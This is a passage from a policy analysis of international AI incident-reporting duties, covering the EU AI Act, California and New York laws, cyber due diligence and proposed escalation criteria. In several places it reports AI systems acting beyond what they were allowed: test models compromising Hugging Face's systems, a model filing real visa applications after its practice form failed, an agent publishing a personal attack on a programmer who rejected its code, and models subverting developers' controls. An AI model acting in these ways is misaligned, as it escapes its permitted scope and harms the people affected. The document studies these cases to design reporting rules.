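Under Annex 13, the state where an aircraft accident occurs must investigate it, whatever the cause. On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. As the state of occurrence, Ukraine had the duty to investigate, and it delegated the work to the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens. The Dutch Safety Board established how the aircraft had come down, while a separate criminal investigation looked for those responsible. Annex 13 requires this separation because the only purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent further accidents. If investigators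 suspect an attack, they must tell the security authorities immediately, but the safety investigation can continue.

MH17 also shows the weakness of relying on the state of occurrence. Ukraine did not control the area where the wreckage fell, and fighting kept the Dutch investigators away for months. A territorial duty depends on the government controlling the territory, and the annex cannot give it that control.

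The states with the most technical knowledge can have interests of their own. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, Ethiopia led the investigation, and American investigators took part because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft in the United States. They later published their disagreements with Ethiopia's final report, arguing that it paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Annex 13 requires the investigating state to send its draft report to the other states and either include the substance of their comments or, if those states wish, append the comments. The manufacturer's home state can therefore argue its case without controlling the result.

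Since 26 November 2026 the annex has also covered remotely piloted aircraft that hold an airworthiness certificate or fly under an international operating authorisation. The pilot may be at a control station in another country, and the state where the station was assembled has a part in the investigation as a state of manufacture. The definition excludes aircraft that fly without a remote pilot, though a state may still choose to investigate their crashes.

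Annex 13 is the most developed of these models for dividing a duty according to what each state can contribute. AI raises the same problem when a system is built in one state, run in another and causes harm in a third. The main drawback of Annex 13 is its complexity, which aviation can manage because registers and certificates identify the states concerned, usually within hours of a crash.

### Cyber operations: must a state stop an attack that passes through?

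Cyberattacks often lack such a paper trail. An attacker may rent servers in two or three countries to hide where an operation began. The victim may know which server sent the harmful traffic long before it can identify the person behind it. If the state where that server is located has a duty to act, the victim can ask that state for help in the meantime.

Governments disagree about whether international law already imposes such a duty. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. The experts listed this as a voluntary norm, so it did not settle the legal question.

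France, the Netherlands, Estonia, Finland, Germany and Japan are among the states that treat due diligence in cyberspace as a legal obligation, and the African Union did the same in a 2024 common position. They generally start from the principle in the Corfu Channel judgment, which refers to "every State's obligation" and does not limit it to the sea. Japan also argued in 2021 that, although it is hard to prove that a state was behind a cyber operation, a victim could still hold the state it came from responsible for failing in its own duty to act.

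Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are not convinced that a binding rule exists, and the United States has not endorsed one either. In 2020 Israel argued that national response teams already share information and help each other, but do so voluntarily. A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it, and Israel saw no such belief behind this cooperation. The United Kingdom said in 2021 that states' description of the UN norm as non-binding indicated there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule for cyberspace.

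The sceptics are right that there is little state practice, since governments rarely accuse each other of breaking a duty of due diligence online. But if the Corfu Channel principle is general, its supporters do not need to prove a separate custom for every new technology. It is harder to establish how much the principle requires. Albania broke the law by failing to give a warning that would have taken little effort. Many supporters of a cyber duty also want states to take reasonable steps to end the operation, which could mean seizing a company's servers or cutting off innocent customers. The judgment is therefore better authority for a duty to warn than for a duty to intervene.

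States and experts also disagree about what a state must know before it has to act. New Zealand said in 2020 that if a binding duty did exist, it should apply only when the state actually knew of the malicious activity, and should require only reasonable steps within its capacity. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial study of the law on cyber operations, argues that a state can also break the duty if it should have known of the operation. But it rejects a general duty to take preventive measures, partly because of the burden this would put on states.

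The case for a duty is weakest for a transit state, which carries the data but has neither the attacker nor the victim on its territory. The *Tallinn* experts concluded that such a state must act if it knows of a sufficiently harmful operation and can take feasible measures to end it. These conditions will seldom hold. Encryption can make harmful traffic look like any other, the data may cross the country in a fraction of a second, and if the state blocks one route, the network may send the data by another. A state that hosts a rented server can act more easily, because it can identify the company that owns the machine and order it to preserve the records or disconnect the customer.

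## Which states and companies do AI rules bind today?

Most AI rules put duties on companies, while the Health Regulations, the nuclear convention and Annex 13 put them on governments. The European Union's AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world whose systems people use in the EU, and California and New York have laws for the developers of the largest models. Each of these laws may require a company to report a serious incident to a public authority. Outside the EU, that authority rarely has a duty to tell another country.

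### The AI Act reaches companies outside Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, calls a company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name a provider, and an organisation that uses the system in its work a deployer. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that Article 2 applies the Act to providers that put a system on the EU market or into service there, wherever they are established. The Act also covers deployers in the EU, and companies outside it if someone in the EU uses their system's output. A Brazilian firm that runs a hiring tool on computers in Brazil and sends the rankings to an employer in Spain therefore falls under the Act, even though the developer state and the host state are both outside the EU.

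The Act's reach depends on whether a system is used in the EU, so it may not cover a system that only causes harm there. Suppose a customer in Asia runs an autonomous system that breaks into a French hospital's network. Nobody in France bought the system or relied on its output, so it is doubtful that the break-in alone would bring the system under Article 2. The Act may still bind the provider if it sells the same system in Europe, but that is partly luck. A territorial duty like the one in the Health Regulations would avoid this gap.

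The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Reports to the state where the incident occurred

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants, decide on loans or help run a power grid, as well as the safety components of some regulated products. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

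The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that is widespread across the EU. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Annex 13 protects aircraft wreckage for the same reason.

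The reporting duty in Article 73 is territorial in one respect, because the place of the incident determines which authority receives the report. But it is not source-agnostic, since a company has to report only if it has reason to connect the harm with its own product. If nobody makes that connection, Article 73 produces no report.

The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. It must also "immediately" notify the European Commission of any serious incident, whether or not it has taken action. For this notification, Article 73 refers to the EU's alert procedure for dangerous products, through which the Commission forwards warnings to the other member states.

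That duty to notify the Commission is the closest thing in AI law to Article 6 of the Health Regulations. It binds a state because of an incident on its territory, even if the company that built the system is on another continent. It is also easier to enforce, because the Commission can sue a member state in the EU's Court of Justice for ignoring the duty. But it binds only 27 states and covers only incidents caused by high-risk AI, and the authority will usually depend on the company to tell it what happened.

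### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed much of it. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) says that late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Under the amendment, the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

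Article 73 was not postponed, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. It probably binds almost nobody yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed. A transitional rule also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the Act for years. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

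A less noticed amendment changes who receives reports of serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. General-purpose models, like those behind the main chatbots, can perform many different tasks. For high-risk systems in this group, the provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office instead of the state where they occurred. The Office must then promptly inform the authority of the member state where the provider, or its legal representative in the EU, is located.

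Suppose an American company uses its own model to build a tool that ranks emergency calls, and has its EU representative in Ireland. Once the high-risk rules apply, if the tool wrongly gives a call in Portugal low priority and the caller dies, the company must tell the AI Office within ten days, and the Office must tell Ireland. The new paragraph does not require anyone to tell Portugal, though the Office may well do so, and would have to notify Portugal before restricting the tool there. If the incident had breached fundamental rights, the Office would presumably also have to inform the national bodies that protect them. Portugal could ask the Office to examine the company, but the Office would have up to four months to say whether it intended to act.

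There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, since one specialised office can compare incidents across Europe and deal with a large developer better than 27 authorities can. But for the companies that make the most capable systems, it moves the duty away from the affected state and towards the state where the company has its address. If an incident happened in Portugal, emergency services there would have more use for the warning than a regulator in Dublin.

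### Reports about the most capable models

Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. These are models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is one. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone it. The Commission has been able to fine providers for breaching it since August 2026.

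The article does not set a deadline in days, but a code of practice does for companies that have signed it. Its deadlines range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for most other serious harm, with five days for theft of the model.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not mention where an incident happens. Read literally, it would require a company that sells its model in the EU to report a death in Brazil to EU authorities, but not to Brazil's government. A court might read the article more narrowly, since the Act is meant to protect people in the EU.

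### California and New York regulate the developer

In July 2025, only China and the EU mandated incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). China's 2023 rules require companies to tell the government about illegal content, which is a narrower category than harm. The proposals in California and New York were still bills at the time, but both have since become law.

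California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

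Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) compare the Californian and European reporting triggers in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Both laws mostly require harm to have already happened. In California, for example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) counts only if it has caused harm. The exception is a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, which is reportable before anyone is hurt. Another trigger is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

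The law applies to the company that trained the model, even if the deaths occur outside California, so it resembles the nuclear convention more than the Health Regulations. Unlike the convention, it does not require reports to be shared with other governments. The Office may pass a report to California's governor and legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients.

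New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The law covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. This gives the state wide reach over companies, but again, who must act does not depend on where people are harmed. Neither law gives an affected country a right to be told about an incident.

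### The treaty that binds states has no duty to report incidents

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) call the convention the only binding international treaty on AI. Eleven states outside the Council took part in the negotiations. Five were Latin American, and none was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

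States that ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention must ensure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more choice in how they address private companies' use of AI. Article 16 requires states to have measures for identifying and managing the risks of AI systems. The convention does not cover national security activities.

Two of the convention's articles require states to share information. Each party must report on how it is carrying out the convention to a conference of all the parties, within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties must also exchange relevant information "as appropriate" about AI's effects on rights and democracy, including effects arising in the private sector. A government could use the second duty to warn other parties about a dangerous system. But the article doesn't specify which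 events require an exchange or how soon it must happen, so a government that kept quiet for a month could plausibly say that it had not yet thought an exchange appropriate.

The convention therefore binds states but does not require them to report particular incidents. The European and American laws require incident reports from companies. Only the part of Article 73 that binds national authorities requires such reports from states.

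### Twenty jurisdictions and 105 records

Most countries have no developer of the most advanced models, so they have to govern systems that companies build elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions in this position, including the EU, India, Brazil, Japan, the United Kingdom, Kenya and the Republic of Korea. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read 101 laws, official guidance documents, strategies and bills that dealt with general-purpose AI. They looked for rules on four subjects, including the reporting of serious incidents.

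A rule on that subject counted if it required someone to notify an authority after serious harm, but not if it covered only near misses. The researchers took their threshold for serious harm from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states. The OECD's definition covers much the same harms as the AI Act's, and adds serious harm to communities. If a completed search found no rule, the researchers recorded a "confirmed absence" to distinguish the result from cases where they had not completed a search.

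The researchers made 105 records on incident reporting, of which 27 were operative provisions and 78 were confirmed absences. Since they studied only twenty jurisdictions, they must have recorded absences at a finer level, presumably for each text that contained no such rule. The split is more even by jurisdiction, with ten of the twenty having no reporting duty of their own. Of these ten, France and Germany rely on EU law, while Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have no duty at all.

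Calling the 27 "operative" is also generous, because they include recommendations and provisions in a Brazilian bill that has been before the legislature for more than three years. Nineteen of the 27 state no consequence for failing to report. Nine place a duty on AI providers, and only three of those are binding and in force. These are Article 55, Article 73 and the new rule on reports to the AI Office, all in the AI Act.

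The eight provisions that place the duty on a public authority are the most useful to compare with the Health Regulations. None of them provides for one government to warn another. Six promise or authorise a reporting system that does not exist yet. The other two already operate, but both keep the information inside one state. A Brazilian resolution requires courts to report AI incidents within 72 hours to another part of the judicial administration, and a Japanese procurement guideline requires public bodies to report them within the government.

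Schwab and colleagues also point out that every duty they found requires one actor to report on something within its own control, such as a company on its own model. Nobody is responsible for combining these reports, whereas WHO does this for outbreaks. If the same failure appeared in three companies' models in three countries, each regulator might see one small incident.

The study acknowledges most of its limits. It leaves out defence, as well as the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. It records what the texts require, not whether anyone complies. Its categories come partly from the AI Act, which helps make the EU's rules look complete. More important here, it covers only texts that deal with general-purpose AI, so a general law on cyberattacks or dangerous products could apply to an AI incident without being counted.

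Some governments seem content to depend on the EU's rules. Switzerland has only one text in the study, which an expert reviewer attributed to its reliance on the AI Act's reach over foreign companies. This may work for safety requirements, if a company finds it cheaper to build one safe product for everyone. It works less well for incident reports, since Article 73 sends them to member states, which Switzerland is not. Schwab and colleagues describe a related argument that companies can easily sell the same model everywhere while giving European customers full documentation and others the minimum. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself and so benefit users everywhere. Both can be right, because a company can sell the same safer model everywhere while reporting only to the authority that the law names.

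### Exceptions in cyber law and voluntary schemes

The clearest exception to this pattern is the EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022, which was not written for AI. It requires hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations to warn their national authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant cyber incident. They must then send a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. Where appropriate, and particularly where the incident concerns more than one member state, the authorities must inform other affected member states and the EU's cybersecurity agency without undue delay.

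The EU's NIS2 directive requires a state to tell other states about incidents, whatever their cause. An incident is any event that compromises data or the services that rely on it, so a hospital must report the loss of its patient records even if it does not know whether a criminal, a faulty update or an autonomous system caused it. NIS2 therefore has the two features that make the Health Regulations distinctive, though only within the EU and only for harm to computer systems and the services they support. The directive would not apply to a chatbot that persuaded people in several countries to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, because it would not compromise a network.

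Cyber laws elsewhere require quick reporting, but usually only to the national authority. In India, guidance from the national cyber response team lists AI-assisted attacks among the events that organisations must report to it within six hours. The guidance gives foreign governments no role. Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents. These contacts could play a role similar to that of the national focal points under the Health Regulations, but states take part voluntarily.

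In 2025 the OECD published a common format for AI incident reports so that different countries' records could be compared, but no state has to use it. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which Wei and Heim date to 2023, searches the web for news reports of incidents and classifies them. WHO can ask a government to verify news reports of outbreaks, but the OECD has no such power for AI incidents, so an incident may stay in its records exactly as a newspaper described it.

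In the United States, the federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported on a voluntary framework for government review of the most advanced models after a White House meeting in August. On 29 September, six companies signed a broader accord with President Trump. The companies present were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

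Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. Doing so would matter for the companies but would not by itself create a duty between states. The promises concern how American companies supervise their own work, and they don't entitle other governments, such as Kenya's or Portugal's, to a warning from the United States.

### One incident, two hospitals

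Suppose in February 2027 an autonomous system from a large Californian developer, built on the company's own model, gets out of control and cuts off access to a hospital's patient records. A patient dies because the doctors cannot see that she is allergic to a drug. The hospital could be in Portugal or Kenya.

| Rule | Hospital in Portugal | Hospital in Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 73** | Probably no report, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet | No report, unless the system also falls under the Act through its use in the EU, and even then no member state is the place of the incident |
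| **AI Act, Article 55** | The company tells the AI Office without undue delay, if the model counts as a systemic risk | Probably the same, because the article does not mention place |
| **California's SB 53** | The company tells California within 15 days of discovering the incident | The same |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | The company tells New York within 72 hours, if the law covers the model and the incident | The same |
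| **NIS2** | The hospital warns the Portuguese authorities within 24 hours, and they inform other member states that are affected | Does not apply |

Portuguese authorities would hear from the hospital within a day, and the AI Office might add the company's account later. In the Kenyan case, officials in Brussels, California and New York could hold reports on the death, but none of these laws would require them to pass the reports to Kenya. Kenya's 2025 AI strategy promises a reporting channel, but the government has not set it up. The Kenyan health ministry would know that a hospital had lost its records, but it might never learn that an AI system was the cause.

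## What would a source-agnostic duty to report AI events look like?

The Health Regulations already require states to report some AI events, because they cover illness whatever its cause. Suppose an autonomous system running a city's waterworks adds far too much of a treatment chemical, and hundreds of people fall ill. The health ministry must assess the event. It can judge the event serious and unusual without knowing that software chose the dose, and those two findings are enough to require notification. If someone used an AI model to design a virus and then released it, every state with patients would have the same duty as in any other outbreak.

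The Regulations define disease broadly enough that the term presumably includes psychosis. A sudden cluster of psychosis among users of one chatbot could therefore count as an event, although the negotiators almost certainly didn't have that in mind. If the ministry later traces an event to an AI system, it should say so in its updates to WHO. WHO would then have no obvious body to pass the finding to, since AI has no equivalent of the IAEA.

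The Regulations cover only health events, so no state has to tell WHO if an autonomous system empties bank accounts, steals a government's data or cuts the power for an evening without making anyone ill. A similar duty for those harms would need a definition of the events it covers, a test for deciding which to report, and a short list of events that states report without applying the test. Each country would also need an office to send and receive reports, and someone would have to follow up reports from outside government.

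### Eight criteria for AI incidents

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt at a test for when an AI incident needs an international response. The paper is a companion to the comparison of European and Californian triggers by Gomez, Harré and colleagues. Gomez, Ball and colleagues drew on the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, and rules from fields such as nuclear safety, aviation, finance and public health. They call the Health Regulations the most mature international system for notifying incidents.

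Their flowchart has three possible outcomes: *escalation*, which mobilises other governments; an *alert*, which passes on information or brings help; and no international action.

| Criterion | What follows | Nearest counterpart in the Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Was AI a causal factor?** | A confident "no" ends the assessment | None |
| **2. Is the system in scope?** | The framework excludes no field | None |
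| **3. Has AI given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone stolen a dangerous model's weights, without confirmed containment? Has the developer lost the ability to stop a system?** | Any "yes" means escalation at once | The four diseases that states must always report |
| **4. Does the incident share a root cause with recent ones?** | Assessors add up the harm from all of them | A link to similar events in other states |
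| **5. Has any type of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?** | Escalation | The question on seriousness |
| **6. Does the spread of the harm call for international coordination?** | Escalation or an alert | The question on international spread |
| **7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?** | Escalation | None |
| **8. Has a near miss exposed a weakness that other systems may share?** | An alert | An occurrence that only creates a potential for disease counts as an event |

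The health instrument requires two "yes" answers, but here one can be enough. A severe accident in one country leads to escalation even if no other state is at risk, which seems inconsistent with the framework's stated purpose of acting only where a national response is insufficient.

Gomez and colleagues also considered asking whether someone caused the harm maliciously, carelessly or by accident. They rejected the idea because other countries need the same warning and help in each case, and because assessors can rarely establish intent in the first days. They cite the Health Regulations as a precedent, since these require a state to report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

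The framework also drops novelty as a separate criterion, on the grounds that it could not justify escalation by itself and would be hard to assess in time. This looks like a mistake. Under the International Health Regulations, an unknown cause counts towards notification, whereas under this framework it does not count towards escalation, and an unexplained event may fail the first criterion.

### How the criteria handled ten incidents

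The researchers then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, which they chose partly because they were awkward cases. Five led to escalation, two led to an alert, and three were discarded.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed spies used Anthropic's coding tool against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalation | Severe harm |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalation | Many small harms with a common cause, across borders |
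| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence | Escalation | Irreversible harm across borders |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-made news and videos | Escalation | Severe combined harm |
| A linked network filled the web with propaganda meant for AI training data | Escalation | Severe harm that is hard to undo |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database with about 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert | Near miss |
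| An AI agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | A sign of worse to come |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use ricin | Discarded | No established link to AI |
| Israel's army reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discarded | Military use |
| OpenAI did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discarded | AI was not part of the cause |

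The test helps find weak points in the criteria, but it cannot measure how often they give the right answer. The people who wrote the criteria also applied them, without an independent panel like the one in the 2009 study of national focal points. The ten incidents are also not fully separate, because the propaganda network was part of the Russian campaign.

Some of the results also conflict with the framework's rules. The second criterion excludes no field, yet the paper excludes the targeting systems because they are military, even though they would have scored highest for severity. It attributes the escalation of the Grok images to the severity of the combined harm in one passage and to cross-border spread in another. If the framework's designers have trouble classifying an incident, officials in a hurry will have more trouble.

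### The ricin plot and the two meanings of "source-agnostic"

In November 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat made arrests over the alleged plot. They seized chemicals for making ricin, a poison found in castor beans, and evidence that someone had scouted targets. The accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and as of April 2026 no public evidence showed that an AI tool had helped.

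Gomez and colleagues therefore discarded the case at the first criterion. If chat records had shown that an AI system gave expert help with the ricin, the third criterion would have required immediate escalation, even though the chemicals and the danger to the public would have been the same.

Under the framework, an incident stays under provisional review while AI's role is unclear, so the decision to discard this one is hard to defend. The researchers themselves ask whether the first criterion needs a "hold for investigation" status. Under the Health Regulations, India would have had to assess the plot wherever the plotters got their advice, because ricin creates a potential for disease.

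The ricin case shows that a duty to report AI events could be source-agnostic in a narrow or a broad sense. Under a narrow duty, a state reports harm caused by an AI system, whether through a fault, misuse or an attack, but it must first find that AI was involved. Under a broad duty, it reports serious harm whether or not AI was involved. The eight criteria are source-agnostic in the narrow sense, and the Health Regulations in the broad sense.

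A narrow duty produces fewer reports and sends them to people who understand AI. But it delays reports, because a company or the police often hold the proof that AI was involved. If an intruder shuts down a power station through a stolen account, the operator's logs may record every command but not whether a person or an autonomous system entered it. An attacker can hide the use of AI, and a government reluctant to report can truthfully say that nobody has proved AI was involved.

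A broad duty removes the excuse for not reporting, but it also covers many more events. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. No AI system was to blame, but every badly affected state would have had to report it. Governments would also have to tell each other about ordinary crime and espionage, which they may want to keep secret, and some reports would duplicate those made under existing cyber rules.

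Another objection to the broad version is that rules based on visible effects miss some harms peculiar to AI, as Gomez and colleagues argue. Pricing programs, for example, can learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to collude, and no service fails when they do. The objection holds for harms that nobody notices. But when a harm is visible and unexplained, only a duty based on effects works before investigators find the cause.

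Some older rules already work this way within a single industry. Schwab and colleagues note that financial regulators can require firms to combine related incidents and look for a common root cause, which is more than any AI-specific rule in their study requires. A broad duty therefore seems better for visible harm. Dangers without visible harm, such as the theft of a model, need a separate list that explicitly mentions AI.

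### Laws that wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues object that the AI Act and SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed. A developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but have no way of learning that the thief later used the model to hurt people. By the time anyone connects the two, a warning is of little use. They propose escalating before harm occurs if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its effects.

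The paper's main example is the Canadian shooting. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity, but did not alert the police because the case did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent threat. The example is awkward because the paper's own criteria exclude it. A lower threshold would also produce many false alarms, because many people write violent things to a chatbot and very few of them attack anyone.

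A breach in the summer of 2026 supports the criticism better. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, describe how OpenAI researchers ran a security test without enough safeguards, and the models compromised another AI company's systems. That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Other developers then found similar undisclosed incidents of their own. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

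OpenAI did notify the EU. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable under the Act but warns that future breaches may not be. So two of the most developed AI laws led to different results for the same event. GovAI notes that the public has learned of such incidents only through independent research and voluntary disclosure.

The American government has since asked for more. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) recounts that an Anthropic model was being tested on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic reported this itself. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official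 in charge of designing the process. Companies would report to the federal government, so the process would not by itself warn another country.

### Many small harms, and harms that never stop

Both laws also treat each incident separately. At the peak, Grok users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues rate a single image at 2 or 3 on the five-level scale, which is below the threshold for escalation. Regulators in twelve jurisdictions nevertheless opened investigations into the images as a whole.

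Their remedy is to assess related incidents together. Incidents with a shared technical cause, such as the same model, count as related if they occur within about 30 days of each other. The period is 60 days for similar uses or groups of users, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models. These periods would have been too short for the Russian campaign, because intelligence services, journalists and media auditors linked its parts months or years afterwards. For three of the campaign's four database entries, there was no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems.

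Grouping does not help when a harm is ongoing and has no clear start. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than 500,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude for signs that the model could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in 1,000 and mild potential in up to one in 50. These figures do not establish that the chatbots caused the problems, but some harm of this kind probably occurs every week in every country with many users. A test of whether harm is crossing borders would therefore always be met, and permanent escalation would soon become meaningless.

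Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring such harms against a tolerance, as banks do with fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises an alarm when losses fall outside the expected range. Chatbot developers would agree on what to count, measure it continuously, and then set the level or rate of increase that requires a report. For example, if the share of users showing signs of psychosis rose from 0.07% to 0.1%, over 200,000 more people would show them each week, even if no single case looked different from before.

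In public health, a country with malaria need not report each season's usual cases. A duty to report AI events modelled on the Regulations could easily include a similar tolerance, so that only harm above the normal level had to be reported. But a harm that was unacceptable from the start could go unreported as long as it stayed steady. Developers also now choose their own measures, and a company that sets its own normal level has a reason to set it high. A public authority would therefore have to set the tolerance, and another rule would have to cover harm below it.

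### A national proposal built on developers' own claims

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) instead defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a company's "national security case". Under this proposal, a company would have to write such a case before releasing an advanced AI system in the United States. The case would be a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system poses no unacceptable danger.

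Suppose the company has claimed that its system cannot meaningfully help a non-expert intercept communications at a power station. If it discovers that the system is coaching someone through such an attack, the claim is false, and the company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if the attack failed. The agency would coordinate the response, could investigate with access to the system, and could order all relevant companies to improve their safeguards.

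Ortega's proposal covers near misses, as reporting rules in other dangerous industries do. In 2024, for example, an American nuclear operator had to report that a backup containment building had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down. The proposal gives company staff a clearer test than asking whether an event could plausibly lead to serious harm. But it also gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega admits this and suggests the agency could review each case and insist on certain broad claims.

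A more basic problem with using the proposal as a model for a duty between states is that only the company and its home government know what the company claimed. A country that has a sudden power outage cannot tell whether the outage weakens a claim in a document it has never seen, and does not know which company's document to ask for. The duty is source-based, so it suits the developer state much better than the affected state.

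### Who would send the reports?

Each state would need an office that others can reach at any hour. Chatham House (2026) recommends giving national AI safety and security institutes formal powers in a crisis and setting the conditions for their use in advance. A proposal published in Just Security calls for a standing network of such institutes, including China, required to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever AI harm crosses a border.

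AI institutes have the right expertise for a narrow duty. For a broad one, national cyber response teams seem a better choice, because hospitals and power companies already report to many of them and somebody is usually on call. The teams could ask an AI institute for help once AI looks like a possible cause.

Reports from outside government would matter even more for AI than they do for health. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who demonstrated a computer worm powered by AI models that anyone can download. The worm copied itself from one machine to the next and changed its strategy as it went. If such a worm escaped, no developer would be watching the model, so a law that relies on developers to report would produce no report. The people whose machines it infected would be the first to notice.

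Wei and Heim cite aviation as evidence for collecting reports from many sources. One study estimated that 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife reached the US aviation authority's reporting systems. Most reports came through one main channel, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total. Wei and Heim also warn against using one system both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because people who fear a fine are less likely to report.

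A duty to report AI events would also need a body with the right to ask governments to verify reports, as WHO has for outbreaks. Gomez and colleagues found that no existing AI incident database independently verifies its reports.

### Few proposals follow the Health Regulations

Several proposals would have governments tell each other about AI incidents, but few seem to be modeled on the Health Regulations, and those few use only parts of them.

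*The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, an opinion article, names the Regulations as a model because they let WHO declare an emergency and coordinate the response. It borrows this final step but leaves out the duty to report, without which WHO would often not know there was an emergency to declare. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the Regulations' reporting and tracking of epidemics as a precedent for a shared set of AI testing tools, rather than for a duty to report. Gomez and colleagues borrow more, including a proposal that states assess their own capacity to handle AI incidents, as they do each year for health. They leave open which institution would run the system.

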